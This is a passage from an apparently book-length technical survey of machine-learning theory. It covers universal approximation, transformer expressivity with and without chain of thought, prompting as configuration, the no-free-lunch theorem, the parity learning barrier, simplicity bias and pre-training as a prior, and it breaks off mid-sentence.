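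The principle holds up better when the agent has to find something by acting. Suppose a lock opens only when all 40 binary digits of its code are right. An agent that contains the code opens the lock on its first attempt, while an agent without it needs about 550 billion attempts on average, however fast it thinks. The missing 40 bits are the kind of information Raj has in mind, and no learning rule can replace them.

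But if the lock clicks after each correct digit, any agent that notices the clicks finds the code with at most 40 wrong digits. The agent's size is the same in both cases, so the first lock is hard because it gives no feedback along the way. A teacher who shows the agent the code once also removes the difficulty, but Raj considers only unassisted learning. He also infers that AI systems could not create ever more powerful successors within a short time. That inference depends on the assumption that they would have to find the missing information by blind search, but people or existing data could supply much of it.

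## Which behaviours a neural network can represent

A neural network has a fixed design and adjustable numbers called *weights*. The design limits which policies the network can express, however it is trained.

### Building a curve from bumps

The simplest networks have one hidden layer of $k$ units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a threshold $\theta_j$ and applies a fixed *activation function* $\sigma$. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

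$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x - \theta_j).$$

George Cybenko proved in 1989 that such networks can approximate any continuous function when $\sigma$ is S-shaped, and Kurt Hornik extended this in 1991 to any continuous, bounded and non-constant $\sigma$. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (1993), Leshno, Lin and colleagues found the exact condition for any $\sigma$ that is piecewise continuous and bounded on every finite interval. Networks of this form can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. The theorem puts no limit on $k$.

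A sketch for a single input shows why this is plausible. Take $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1. A large weight makes the rise a near-vertical step, so $\sigma(1000(x-0.3))$ is almost 0 at $x = 0.29$ and almost 1 at $x = 0.31$. Subtracting a second step at 0.4 leaves a bump that is about 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and about 0 elsewhere. A row of such bumps with suitable heights can approximate any continuous curve. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1, 50 bumps of width 0.02 (100 units) follow it from 0 to 1 with an error of about 0.01. Leshno and colleagues reduce the case of several inputs to the case of one by using the fact that sums of functions that each depend on a single weighted combination of the inputs can approximate any continuous function.

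Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree 3, for example, has degree at most 3, however many units there are. When $\sigma$ is smooth and not a polynomial, the proof can use derivatives instead of bumps. The difference between two units with slightly different weights, divided by the difference in weight, approximates a derivative of $\sigma(wx+\theta)$ with respect to $w$. At $w = 0$, the $k$-th derivative is $x^k\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)$, and some threshold $\theta$ makes the factor $\sigma^{(k)}(\theta)$ non-zero. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, and hence every polynomial, and polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval.

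Removing the thresholds can also limit what a network can represent. If $\sigma$ is the sine function and there are no thresholds, every sum of units changes sign when $x$ does, so no such network can approximate the cosine near zero.

### Size, data and unfamiliar inputs

The required size grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For a function of ten inputs, the grid of 50 intervals becomes a grid of $50^{10}$ cells, or about $10^{17}$. *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) gives the classical rate as $\varepsilon^{-d}$ hidden units, up to a constant, for an error of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ inputs. Halving the error with ten inputs therefore multiplies the size by 1,024. Adding layers can reduce the required size for some functions. Matus Telgarsky proved in 2015 that some functions require an exponential number of parameters in a shallow network but only a linear number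 in a deep one.

The universal approximation theorem assumes that the target function is known everywhere, but a trainer has only a finite set of examples. With the common activation $\max(0,z)$, three units can produce a triangular spike that is zero outside an interval of any chosen width. Adding such a spike between two data points doesn't change the network's output at any data point, so a network that fits all the examples can still output any value between them.

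The guarantee also covers only inputs in the region. Suppose a network matches its target exactly for inputs from 0 to 1. Adding the unit $1000\max(0, x-1)$ doesn't change its output on that interval, but raises it by 1,000 at $x = 2$. For an agent, a history longer or stranger than those in the region is also an input outside it, and the theorem does not restrict the agent's action there.

### From values to actions

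Policies pose a further difficulty because the rule "take the best action" is usually discontinuous. Suppose a robot's position $s$ lies between 0 and 1, going left is worth $s$ and going right is worth $1-s$. Both values change smoothly, but the best action switches abruptly at $s = 0.5$. A continuous network that outputs the probability of going left must pass through 0.5 near the switch, where its error is at least one half. Hornik's second theorem covers discontinuous targets, but it guarantees only a small average error, so the network may still be badly wrong in a small region around the switch.

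The usual remedy is to have the network estimate the value of each action and the agent take the action with the highest estimate. The estimates can then be continuous even though the choice changes abruptly. But at $s = 0.501$ the two values differ by only 0.002, so an error of 0.01 in the estimates can reverse the choice.

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, limit the damage from such reversals in a finite Markov decision process. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and suppose that the estimates $\hat Q$ are within $\delta$ of it everywhere. If $a$ is the best action and the agent prefers $b$, then

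$$Q^*(s,b) \ge \hat Q(s,b) - \delta \ge \hat Q(s,a) - \delta \ge Q^*(s,a) - 2\delta.$$

Each choice therefore costs at most $2\delta$. The agent may pay this cost again at every later step, with discounting, so its total loss is at most

$$2\delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* derive the same bound in a few lines. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is at most 2. Values here are discounted sums without the factor $1-\gamma$ in the earlier definition of return, so the highest possible value is 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

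An agent with two levers can lose this much. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.98, so their true values are 100 and 99.98. Estimates of 99.99 for both are within 0.01 of the truth. If the agent breaks the tie the wrong way, it pulls the worse lever forever and collects 98 instead of 100.

The bound is weaker than the figure of 2 per cent suggests, because it assumes an error of only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 100, or one part in 10,000. With an error of one part in 100, $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound would be 200, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 100. The designer also can't measure $\delta$ directly, since that requires the optimal values. Singh and Yee describe a substitute for cases where the environment is known. The designer recomputes each state's value from the estimates one step ahead and finds the largest change. Dividing this change by $1-\gamma$ gives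 an upper limit on the error in the state values, so certifying an error of at most 0.01 requires every change to be at most 0.0001.

A small loss of reward also doesn't guarantee the desired behaviour. The agent with the two levers loses only 2 per cent but disagrees with the optimal policy at every step. Singh and Yee warn that discounting can make failing at a task look like a small loss. For example, suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 500 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that reward is worth about 0.007 at the start, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that amount.

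Armstrong and Mindermann's matching reward, which gives 1 for following a chosen policy and 0 otherwise, avoids this problem. Every mismatch lowers the value by exactly 1, so any estimates with errors below one half reproduce the policy exactly. But where the policy changes abruptly between neighbouring states, these values jump by 1, and a continuous network has an error of at least one half at the jump. This difficulty doesn't arise for text of bounded length, because there are only finitely many such strings and a continuous function can take any values at finitely many separate points.

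### A single pass through a transformer

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each *token* (a word or part of a word) into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention* replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average of information from the positions available to it. The weights depend on how well the vectors match, and each unit that computes such an average is called an *attention head*. A small network then processes each position separately.

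Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) that transformers can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a closed and bounded region, if the input vectors encode their positions. Without that encoding, reordering the input can only reorder the output in the same way. In their proof, attention gives every token a label that depends on the whole sequence, so "bank" gets one label next to "river" and another next to "loan". The small networks then turn each label into the desired output. According to Petrov, the number of layers in this construction grows as $\delta^{-d}$, where $\delta$ is now the spacing of a grid on the inputs and $d$ is the dimension of each input vector. For a spacing of 0.1 and ten dimensions, that is on the order of ten billion layers.

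The theorem fixes the length of the sequence and lets the network grow. If the network stays fixed while the input gets longer, the problems it can solve are limited. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one pass through a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰ if the transformer's precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input, and with a number of gates that grows only polynomially. The gates include ones that check whether most of their inputs are 1. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends this limit to transformers with far more precision than is practical.

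Tracking shuffled cups probably lies above this ceiling. The input lists $n$ rearrangements of five cups, each applied to the result of the last, and the answer is the final position of each cup. Complexity theorists widely conjecture, but have not proved, that no family of TC⁰ circuits can solve this problem for all $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal see the ceiling as a consequence of the parallelism that lets transformers train quickly. Transformers process all positions at once, and any equally parallel design will probably face similar limits.

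The ceiling matters less for inputs of moderate length. Two successive shuffles amount to one combined shuffle, so a network can merge neighbouring pairs in parallel and repeat until one shuffle remains. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. A network with enough layers for 20 rounds could in principle represent the task for every list of up to a million shuffles, but if the conjecture is true, no fixed number of layers would be enough for lists of every length.

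### Writing down intermediate steps

A transformer can also write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and read them before it answers. For the cups, it can write down the positions after each shuffle. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next shuffle, so one pass can compute it with a small, fixed amount of work. The text serves as memory, and the number of sequential steps grows with its length.

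How much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that it adds little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds power on sequential problems if the number grows in proportion to the length itself. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a linear number of steps is enough for every *regular language*, meaning every yes-or-no question about a string that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can answer in one reading. One such question is whether a claim about the final position of the cups is true. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), in a review of these bounds, reports that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary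 computers can solve in polynomial time.

| Steps written for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer of fixed size can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| About $n$ | At least every regular language |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers* gives a larger class than P for polynomially many steps, but it allows a different network for each input length, so the designer can build extra information into each one. The table implies that the same weights can represent more policies if the agent may write before it acts. Making the agent answer at once saves time but also rules out some policies, at least on long inputs.

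### Configuring a fixed network through its prompt

In all the results so far, the designer chooses the weights to suit the task. Users of language models usually keep the weights fixed and change the *prompt*, the text that comes before the input. Theorists also study *soft prompts*, which are lists of vectors that needn't correspond to words, and *prefix-tuning*, which inserts such vectors at every layer.

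In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023), Wang and colleagues constructed a transformer that can approximate any function in a large class to a given accuracy, if it is given the right soft prompt. Petrov objects that the network's size and weights depend on the accuracy required. The designer effectively builds in a numbered list of all functions that differ from one another by more than the permitted error, and the prompt selects one.

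*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) removed this dependence. In its construction, a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on the surface of a sphere, and greater accuracy only requires a longer prefix. On a sphere, the match that attention computes between two vectors measures how close they are. Each prefix vector can therefore mark a location and carry the function's value there, and attention averages the values of the nearest locations. The prefix vectors play the same role as the bumps in the one-layer network. For functions of whole sequences, the number of layers grows linearly with the sequence's length. Petrov has since proved similar results for recurrent networks, which have no attention, by writing a small programming language whose programs compile into a network's weights.

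These proofs still choose special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that random ones will do. Their network has a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. The soft prompt makes it imitate a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a function's value at $x$ from $n$ known points $x_i$ with values $y_i$:

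$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}.$$

This is an average of the known values in which nearby points count most, and $h$ sets how near they must be. Attention computes an average of the same form, so Hsu and Lai need only find a prompt vector $p_i$ for each known point that produces the right weight and value. If $x$ has $d$ coordinates, each $p_i$ must satisfy $d+2$ linear equations. The first $d$ make the weight depend on the distance between $x$ and $x_i$, and another sets the value to $y_i$. The last adjusts the weight's overall size and makes the prompt as a whole outweigh the input's attention to itself. The equations have a solution unless the network's weights happen to satisfy an exact relation, which has probability zero if those weights are random.

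The main constraint is again the length of the prompt. For functions with a bounded slope on a $d$-dimensional region, the expected squared error falls with prompt length $n$ as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. In one dimension, a prompt 1,000 times as long reduces the typical error tenfold. In ten dimensions, the same reduction requires a prompt $10^{12}$ times as long. Smoother functions need shorter prompts. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives a prompt length of order $\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ measures smoothness and $p$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and an error of 0.01, the length is about 100,000 for $\beta = 2$ and 100 for $\beta = 5$, up to constants.

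Hsu and Lai conclude that pre-training is optional in this sense. But their prompt contains the target function's values at many points, and the network only interpolates between them. Writing such a prompt requires already knowing most of the behaviour, as writing the matching reward does.

### Programs as prompts

A prompt can be far shorter than a list of values if it contains a program. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one finite transformer that computes every computable function, given the right prompt for each. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two unlimited tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. An alphabet of 23 tokens is enough for the programs, the inputs and the record of the computation.

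The transformer executes the program by writing down each step. It has no separate store for the tapes, so it reads a digit by using attention to find the step that wrote it. A computation of $t$ steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes on the order of $t\log t$ written steps, which is close to what a transformer designed for that one function can achieve. The constant factors are large, however. A two-tape Turing machine with 100 working states becomes a program of 2,701 instructions, and each time the program jumps across 1,000 of them, the transformer writes 1,000 plus or minus signs to count the distance.

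This transformer plays the same role as the interpreter in the invariance theorem. Its weights favour no behaviour over any other, so the prompt determines what it does and must contain all the information that distinguishes one behaviour from another. For the earlier table of $2^{40}$ answers fixed by coin tosses, the prompt would need roughly 240 billion tokens.

Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. They also replaced normal attention, which is spread over many positions, with a version that attends only to the best match. The construction therefore establishes what some transformer can represent, but nobody has shown that training on ordinary text produces one like it.

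### What a prefix cannot change in an ordinary model

Petrov began by trying to prove that prompting is fundamentally limited, and he did find a restriction that applies to any attention layer, whatever its weights. Suppose a head gives three input words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix vector competes with them for attention, and if it takes half of the total, the words keep 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratios stay the same, because each depends only on how well the words match the position that is reading them. If $o$ is the head's output without the prefix, $v$ the information the prefix vector carries and $\alpha$ its share of the attention, the new output is

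$$(1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha v.$$

The prefix can push the output towards $v$, but it can't make the head attend mostly to the second word, which changing the model's weights can do. In Petrov's experiments, prefix-tuning failed to teach entirely new tasks that a model learned easily with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights. Both methods had the same number of adjustable parameters. Prefixes did bring out and combine skills the model already had. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) likewise describes prefix-tuning as strongest when there are few examples and the new task is a mix of tasks from pre-training.

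The restriction doesn't contradict the universality theorems, because in their constructions the input attends to the prompt, and it doesn't matter how the input's words attend to one another. In a deep network, a shift in an early layer also changes the vectors that later layers compare, so it can indirectly alter the attention patterns in those layers.

Ordinary models differ from the constructions in ways that probably matter. They rescale their vectors at every layer, whereas Petrov's proofs for transformers need vectors of any length. Hsu and Lai's prompt vectors also get longer as the permitted error shrinks. In one dimension, their bound on a vector's length rises a hundredfold for each tenfold reduction in error. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) adds that the proof for prefix-tuning comes with no method for finding the prefix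 and no experiments. Petrov leaves open whether models pre-trained on internet text are universal in this sense, but his experiments with LoRA show that some tasks are easy to teach by changing the weights and hard to teach with a prefix.

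## Which behaviours training finds, and how pre-training changes them

A network that can represent a behaviour may never learn it from training. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that even a histogram can approximate any continuous function if it divides the inputs into enough cells and stores a value for each. But a histogram gives no useful prediction for a cell without data. A learner's behaviour on inputs it hasn't seen depends on its inductive bias.

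### No free lunch

Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict what 0 maps to. About 288 quintillion functions fit these examples, and whatever the learner predicts is right for exactly one nineteenth of them. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all functions therefore gives every answer a probability of 1/19. This is a simple form of the *no free lunch theorem*.

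Past success doesn't remove the need for a bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one such function, that survive a day only if their function maps that day's number to itself. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors map those numbers to themselves. But if the original population contained all functions equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors will survive a new number on the fourth day. The same counting applies to a learner that tries to infer from earlier problems which kind of problem will come next.

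The no free lunch theorem gives equal weight to all functions, and nearly all of them resemble a table of answers filled in by coin tosses. Fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length have a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit those problems. If so, a preference for simple functions helps in practice and does harm mostly on problems that don't come up.

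This answer rests on an assumption about the world, and what counts as "simple" still depends on the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that any prior favours simplicity in some language, because one can always give the most likely functions the shortest codes. Which functions a trained network tends to learn is therefore an empirical question.

### A simple function that gradient descent misses

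Parity shows how far training can fall short of what a model can represent. Each input is 100 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the correct output $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the bits at a secret set $S$ of positions. This product is −1 if an odd number of those bits are −1, and +1 otherwise.

If $S$ has 50 members, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units can represent the function. Let $s$ be the number of −1s in the set. Units that compute $\max(0,s)$, $\max(0,s-1)$ and so on can combine into a zigzag that is 0 at every even $s$ and 1 at every odd $s$.

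The secret is also easy to find with the right algorithm. Each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 with 100 unknowns, one for whether each bit belongs to $S$. Solving 110 of these equations reveals $S$ with a probability above 99.9 per cent. Solomonoff's predictor would also learn the rule quickly, because a program for the rule needs only about 100 bits to specify $S$, plus a short fixed part.

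Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to how the average error depends on it. Let $f_w(x)$ be the network's output and $g_j$ its derivative with respect to the weight $w_j$. For half the squared error, the gradient is

$$\mathbf{E}[f_w(x)\,g_j(x)] - \mathbf{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)].$$

Only the second term, which measures the correlation between $g_j$ and the parity of $S$, depends on the secret. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is another parity, which is +1 as often as −1. No function can correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated functions. The squares of $g_j$'s correlations with all $2^{100}$ parities add up to exactly $\mathbf{E}[g_j^2]$, so their average is $\mathbf{E}[g_j^2]/2^{100}$.

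If $g_j$ has a typical size of 1, the part of the gradient that depends on $S$ has a typical size of $2^{-50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. A gradient estimate from $B$ random examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, so the trainer would need around $10^{30}$ examples to detect the part that depends on $S$. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah published this argument in 2017.

This result applies to gradients averaged over many examples, and it is weaker when there are fewer possible secrets. If the trainer knows that $S$ has only three members, there are 161,700 candidates, and the signal can reach about 0.0025, which can be detected with a few hundred thousand examples.

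A teacher who shows intermediate steps removes the difficulty. Suppose the teacher reads the bits in order and writes down the running product $y$ of the secret bits so far. At each step, the learner sees the previous $y$ and the current bit $x$. The next entry is $yx$ if the bit belongs to $S$ and $y$ if it doesn't, so the learner chooses between two rules instead of $2^{100}$. Let its prediction be $ay + byx$, with both weights starting at zero. The gradient for $b$ is −1 if the bit belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise, and 100 worked examples are enough to tell the two cases apart at every step. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in 2022 that intermediate supervision can make parities of this kind learnable for neural sequence models.

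In the previous section, written steps extended what a transformer could represent. Here the network could represent the answer without them, but the steps make it possible for training to find it. Someone must be able to work out those steps, though. A worked example also provides much more information than an answer alone. If all 100 bits are −1, the running product changes sign exactly at the members of $S$, so this one example reveals all of $S$.

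### What networks prefer

Parity has a short program, yet training fails to find it, so networks can't favour exactly the same functions as Solomonoff induction. They still favour simple functions in many other cases. One way to measure this is to choose the weights at random and record which function the network computes. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions from seven binary inputs to a yes-or-no output. If random weights produced them all equally often, no feasible sample would contain the same function twice. In 2018, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that simple functions appeared repeatedly.

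A calculation for the perceptron, a network with a single unit, suggests why. Only one function outputs "no" for every input, while a vast number output "yes" for about half. Choosing weights at random spreads probability far more evenly over the possible numbers of "yes" outputs than over functions. Any one function that gives the same output for nearly every input is therefore far more likely than any one function that splits its outputs evenly. For larger networks, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings produces functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

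Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this bias also describes which functions training finds. They treated the probability of each function under random weights as a Bayesian prior and updated it on the training examples. The resulting posterior accurately predicted which functions networks learned by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples.

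They also found that the bias towards simplicity exactly offsets the increase in the number of functions with complexity. Suppose there are about a thousand functions with a complexity of 10 bits and about a million with a complexity of 20 bits. If each 20-bit function is a thousand times less likely than each 10-bit one, the two groups have the same total probability. With a weaker bias, the complex functions would dominate because there are so many more of them.

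The bias depends on how the network is set up. In what physicists call the chaotic regime, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. The 2023 preprint of the same paper proves that in the fully chaotic limit all functions are equally likely. A network in that limit, like the creatures on their fourth day, could do no better than chance on inputs it had not seen.

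Most of this evidence comes from small classification problems. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general, and what it implies for practical training methods.

### Longer inputs than in training

Another test is whether a network that has learned a task on short inputs can do it on longer ones. The *Chomsky hierarchy* sorts such tasks by the memory they need: a fixed number of states at the lowest level, then a stack, then a tape of limited length, then an unlimited tape. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks from different levels. Transformers failed on most of them when given longer inputs, including some at the lowest level. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a controlled memory, generalised on tasks at the lowest level and on tasks that require counting. Only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalised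 on the harder tasks. In some cases, no amount of data or training helped, even though the network fitted its training examples perfectly.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) later trained single networks on all 15 tasks at once, with sequences of 256 symbols. Large transformers did best at that length but failed at 1,024 symbols. The paper also tests networks on sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of previous bits. Large transformers and LSTMs both matched the exact Bayesian predictor for these sources at 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs got only somewhat worse, while the transformers failed.

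Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, think the likely cause is how transformers encode positions. Training on positions 1 to 256 alone doesn't determine how a network treats position 257, because many rules agree through position 256 and differ afterwards. The exact predictor applies the same rule at any length, but nothing in the training data makes a transformer do so.

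Changing the encoding helps. Ruoss and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers generalise better to longer inputs if the positions in their training sequences are labelled with increasing numbers drawn at random from a much larger range. But the general problem remains open. Li and Teng list longer test sequences among the cases their guarantees don't cover, and *From AGI to ASI* still lists tasks with very long contexts among the clear weaknesses of current models.

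### Training on random programs

A designer can try to use training data to give a network a bias it lacks. An ideally trained network predicts like a Bayesian mixture of its training sources, so Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs to make them approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

Their programs used a language with seven instructions, which move a pointer along a tape, change the number under it, jump or print. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They compared transformers, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks, some with a stack or tape, in three sizes each, and trained each network on 64 million sequences.

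Most random programs print little of interest. Sampling instructions in more useful combinations produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Under mild conditions, such sampling provably still gives a universal mixture, which is the ordinary Solomonoff mixture for some other universal machine. A designer can therefore choose the machine by choosing the data. This freedom is useful, but it also allows Leike and Hutter's bad priors, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting machine is sensible.

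Solomonoff's predictor can't be computed, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on its loss, which they calculated from the programs that generated the test sequences. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose, so we can't tell from this how close they came to the ideal. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. On the 15 tasks, transformers benefited most from training on random programs, though the gain in accuracy was small.

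The evidence is stronger for simpler sources, where exact Bayesian predictions are available. Genewein and colleagues describe experiments with coins whose bias changes at unknown moments. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about 0.01 nats. Networks trained on one pattern of changes did less well on another, as the exact algorithm for the first pattern does, so in this case the training data did determine the prior.

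*From AGI to ASI* extends the idea to language models by describing pre-training on internet text as an approximation to universal compression that improves with scale. It suggests adding explicit planning to obtain a general agent. Human text has an advantage over random programs because it already concerns tasks that people want done. But no collection of text covers the output of every program, and large transformers are not universal computers. *From AGI to ASI* calls its own arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

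### Pre-training as a new prior

Ebtekar and colleagues offer a way to describe what pre-training changes, by giving Solomonoff's machine access to information $q$, which can stand for a set of training data or the weights of a trained network. Let $M^q(x)$ be the probability that a random program with access to $q$ prints a string that begins with $x$. A behaviour then has high probability if its description is short *given* $q$. For example, specifying *Hamlet* normally takes the whole text, perhaps compressed, but someone who knows the play needs only its title.

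*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* illustrates the same effect with programs. If a piece of code often appears in programs that have worked before, a learner can give it a short name. Every program that uses the code then becomes shorter and therefore more likely. The time to find a program by search is proportional to $2^\ell$, where $\ell$ is its encoded length in bits, so saving 30 bits makes the search about a billion times faster.

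The main theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor $p$. If $L$ is the total log loss in bits, then for every string $x$

$$L(M^q,x) - L(p,x) \le \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c.$$

Here $M^{p,q}$ has access to both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The fraction measures how much $p$'s code reveals about $x$ that $q$ does not. A rival that contains next year's football results can predict them better, but its advantage is limited to about the number of bits that this knowledge saves. There is also a proof that no short program can create such information from nothing.

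This makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary for prediction. A designer with a more suitable programming language can include an interpreter for it in $q$, and programs can then use the interpreter with a short reference. More data is useful only if it makes some things easier to find than others. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Jorge Luis Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. The library is useless as training data because directions to any one book are as long as the book.

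The theorem concerns prediction with unlimited computation, so it doesn't establish that real pre-training has this effect. Compression provides indirect evidence that it does. A symbol that a predictor gives probability $q_t$ takes about $-\log_2 q_t$ bits to store, so good predictions make small files. Genewein and colleagues report the following results from an experiment by Delétang and colleagues, in which transformers compressed other kinds of data after being trained only on text. The numbers give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

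| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose format | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG for images, FLAC for speech | – | 61.7 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The smallest transformer in the table learned to predict text well, but using its predictions to compress images and speech more than doubled the size of the files. The largest version of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, compressed images and speech better than the specialised formats. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* that small models can handle several kinds of data if they train on them all, but generally transfer poorly to new kinds. Apparently only much larger models,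 perhaps trained on more varied data, learn patterns general enough to transfer.

These percentages don't include the size of the model. The largest model takes up about 140 gigabytes, while each test set was one gigabyte. As in Legg's accounting, the information that makes the model general is already in it when the test begins.

Pre-training may also let an agent learn from other people's experience, which the dogmatic prior prevented. Human text contains many reports of what people did and what followed. A model that has learned how such reports relate to its own situation can correct a false belief that an action is dangerous without trying the action. But if the text wrongly describes an action as dangerous, the model may learn that error too.

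### Prompts, new weights and what stays the same

If pre-training gives a model a prior, a prompt works as evidence. For example, if a model has trained on coins of every bias, a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails makes it predict heads about 70 per cent of the time. Genewein and colleagues report that, for a Bayesian predictor, some prompt will single out any one task with positive weight in the training distribution. No prompt can single out a task with zero weight there.

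Prompting can also fail to make a model combine familiar tasks. Suppose a user wants the model to expect a coin that lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, with equal probability. A prompt of twenty heads and eighty tails points to the first possibility, and one of eighty heads and twenty tails points to the second. Fifty of each makes the model predict a fair coin, which the user wanted to rule out. No sequence of tosses narrows its predictions to exactly two possibilities. Fine-tuning can do this because, unlike a prompt, it changes the prior.

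Pre-training leaves the biases of the architecture and the training method in place. The parity argument applies to any starting weights chosen without knowing the secret, including those of a language model. Further training on inputs and answers alone would therefore still produce a gradient that contains almost no information about $S$. But a model that can write and run code might recognise the problem from 110 examples in its prompt and solve the equations. The algorithm for solving them is in many textbooks, so after pre-training it takes only a few words to specify.

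The prior also determines how often a model produces good answers before anyone rewards it, which matters for reinforcement learning.

### Outside the training distribution

The main objection to this account is that a low log loss in training does not guarantee good predictions on inputs outside the training distribution. Genewein and colleagues accept this, saying that a network may differ arbitrarily from the Bayesian predictor on such inputs. For example, the transformers that failed on long sequences had matched the exact predictor almost perfectly on short ones.

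Language models may not be close to Bayesian predictors even on ordinary inputs. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor's prediction should not change on average when it extends the sequence with samples from its own predictions. Falck and colleagues tested leading language models and found that they systematically violated this condition. Genewein and colleagues, who cite these tests, reply that the theory only describes a network with the lowest possible loss, which no real network reaches. This reconciles the theory with the tests, but makes it less informative about the models people use.

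A more general reply follows from no free lunch. No learner has a guarantee for unseen inputs unless it assumes something about them, so the objection applies to every learner and can't by itself favour a different method. How well a model does on new inputs depends on whether its biases suit them. Genewein and colleagues suggest two reasons why large models often do well on tasks that seem new. The training data may be so broad that few tasks are really new, or the architecture's biases may help the model generalise beyond its data. They consider it an open question which explanation is right. Designers should collect more varied data if it is the first, and look for better architectures if it is the second.

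Li and Teng give a partial guarantee for a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose that no task is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training, and that the network's log loss is within $\eta$ bits of the minimum. On average over the new mix, its total squared prediction error exceeds that of the ideal predictor for that mix by at most

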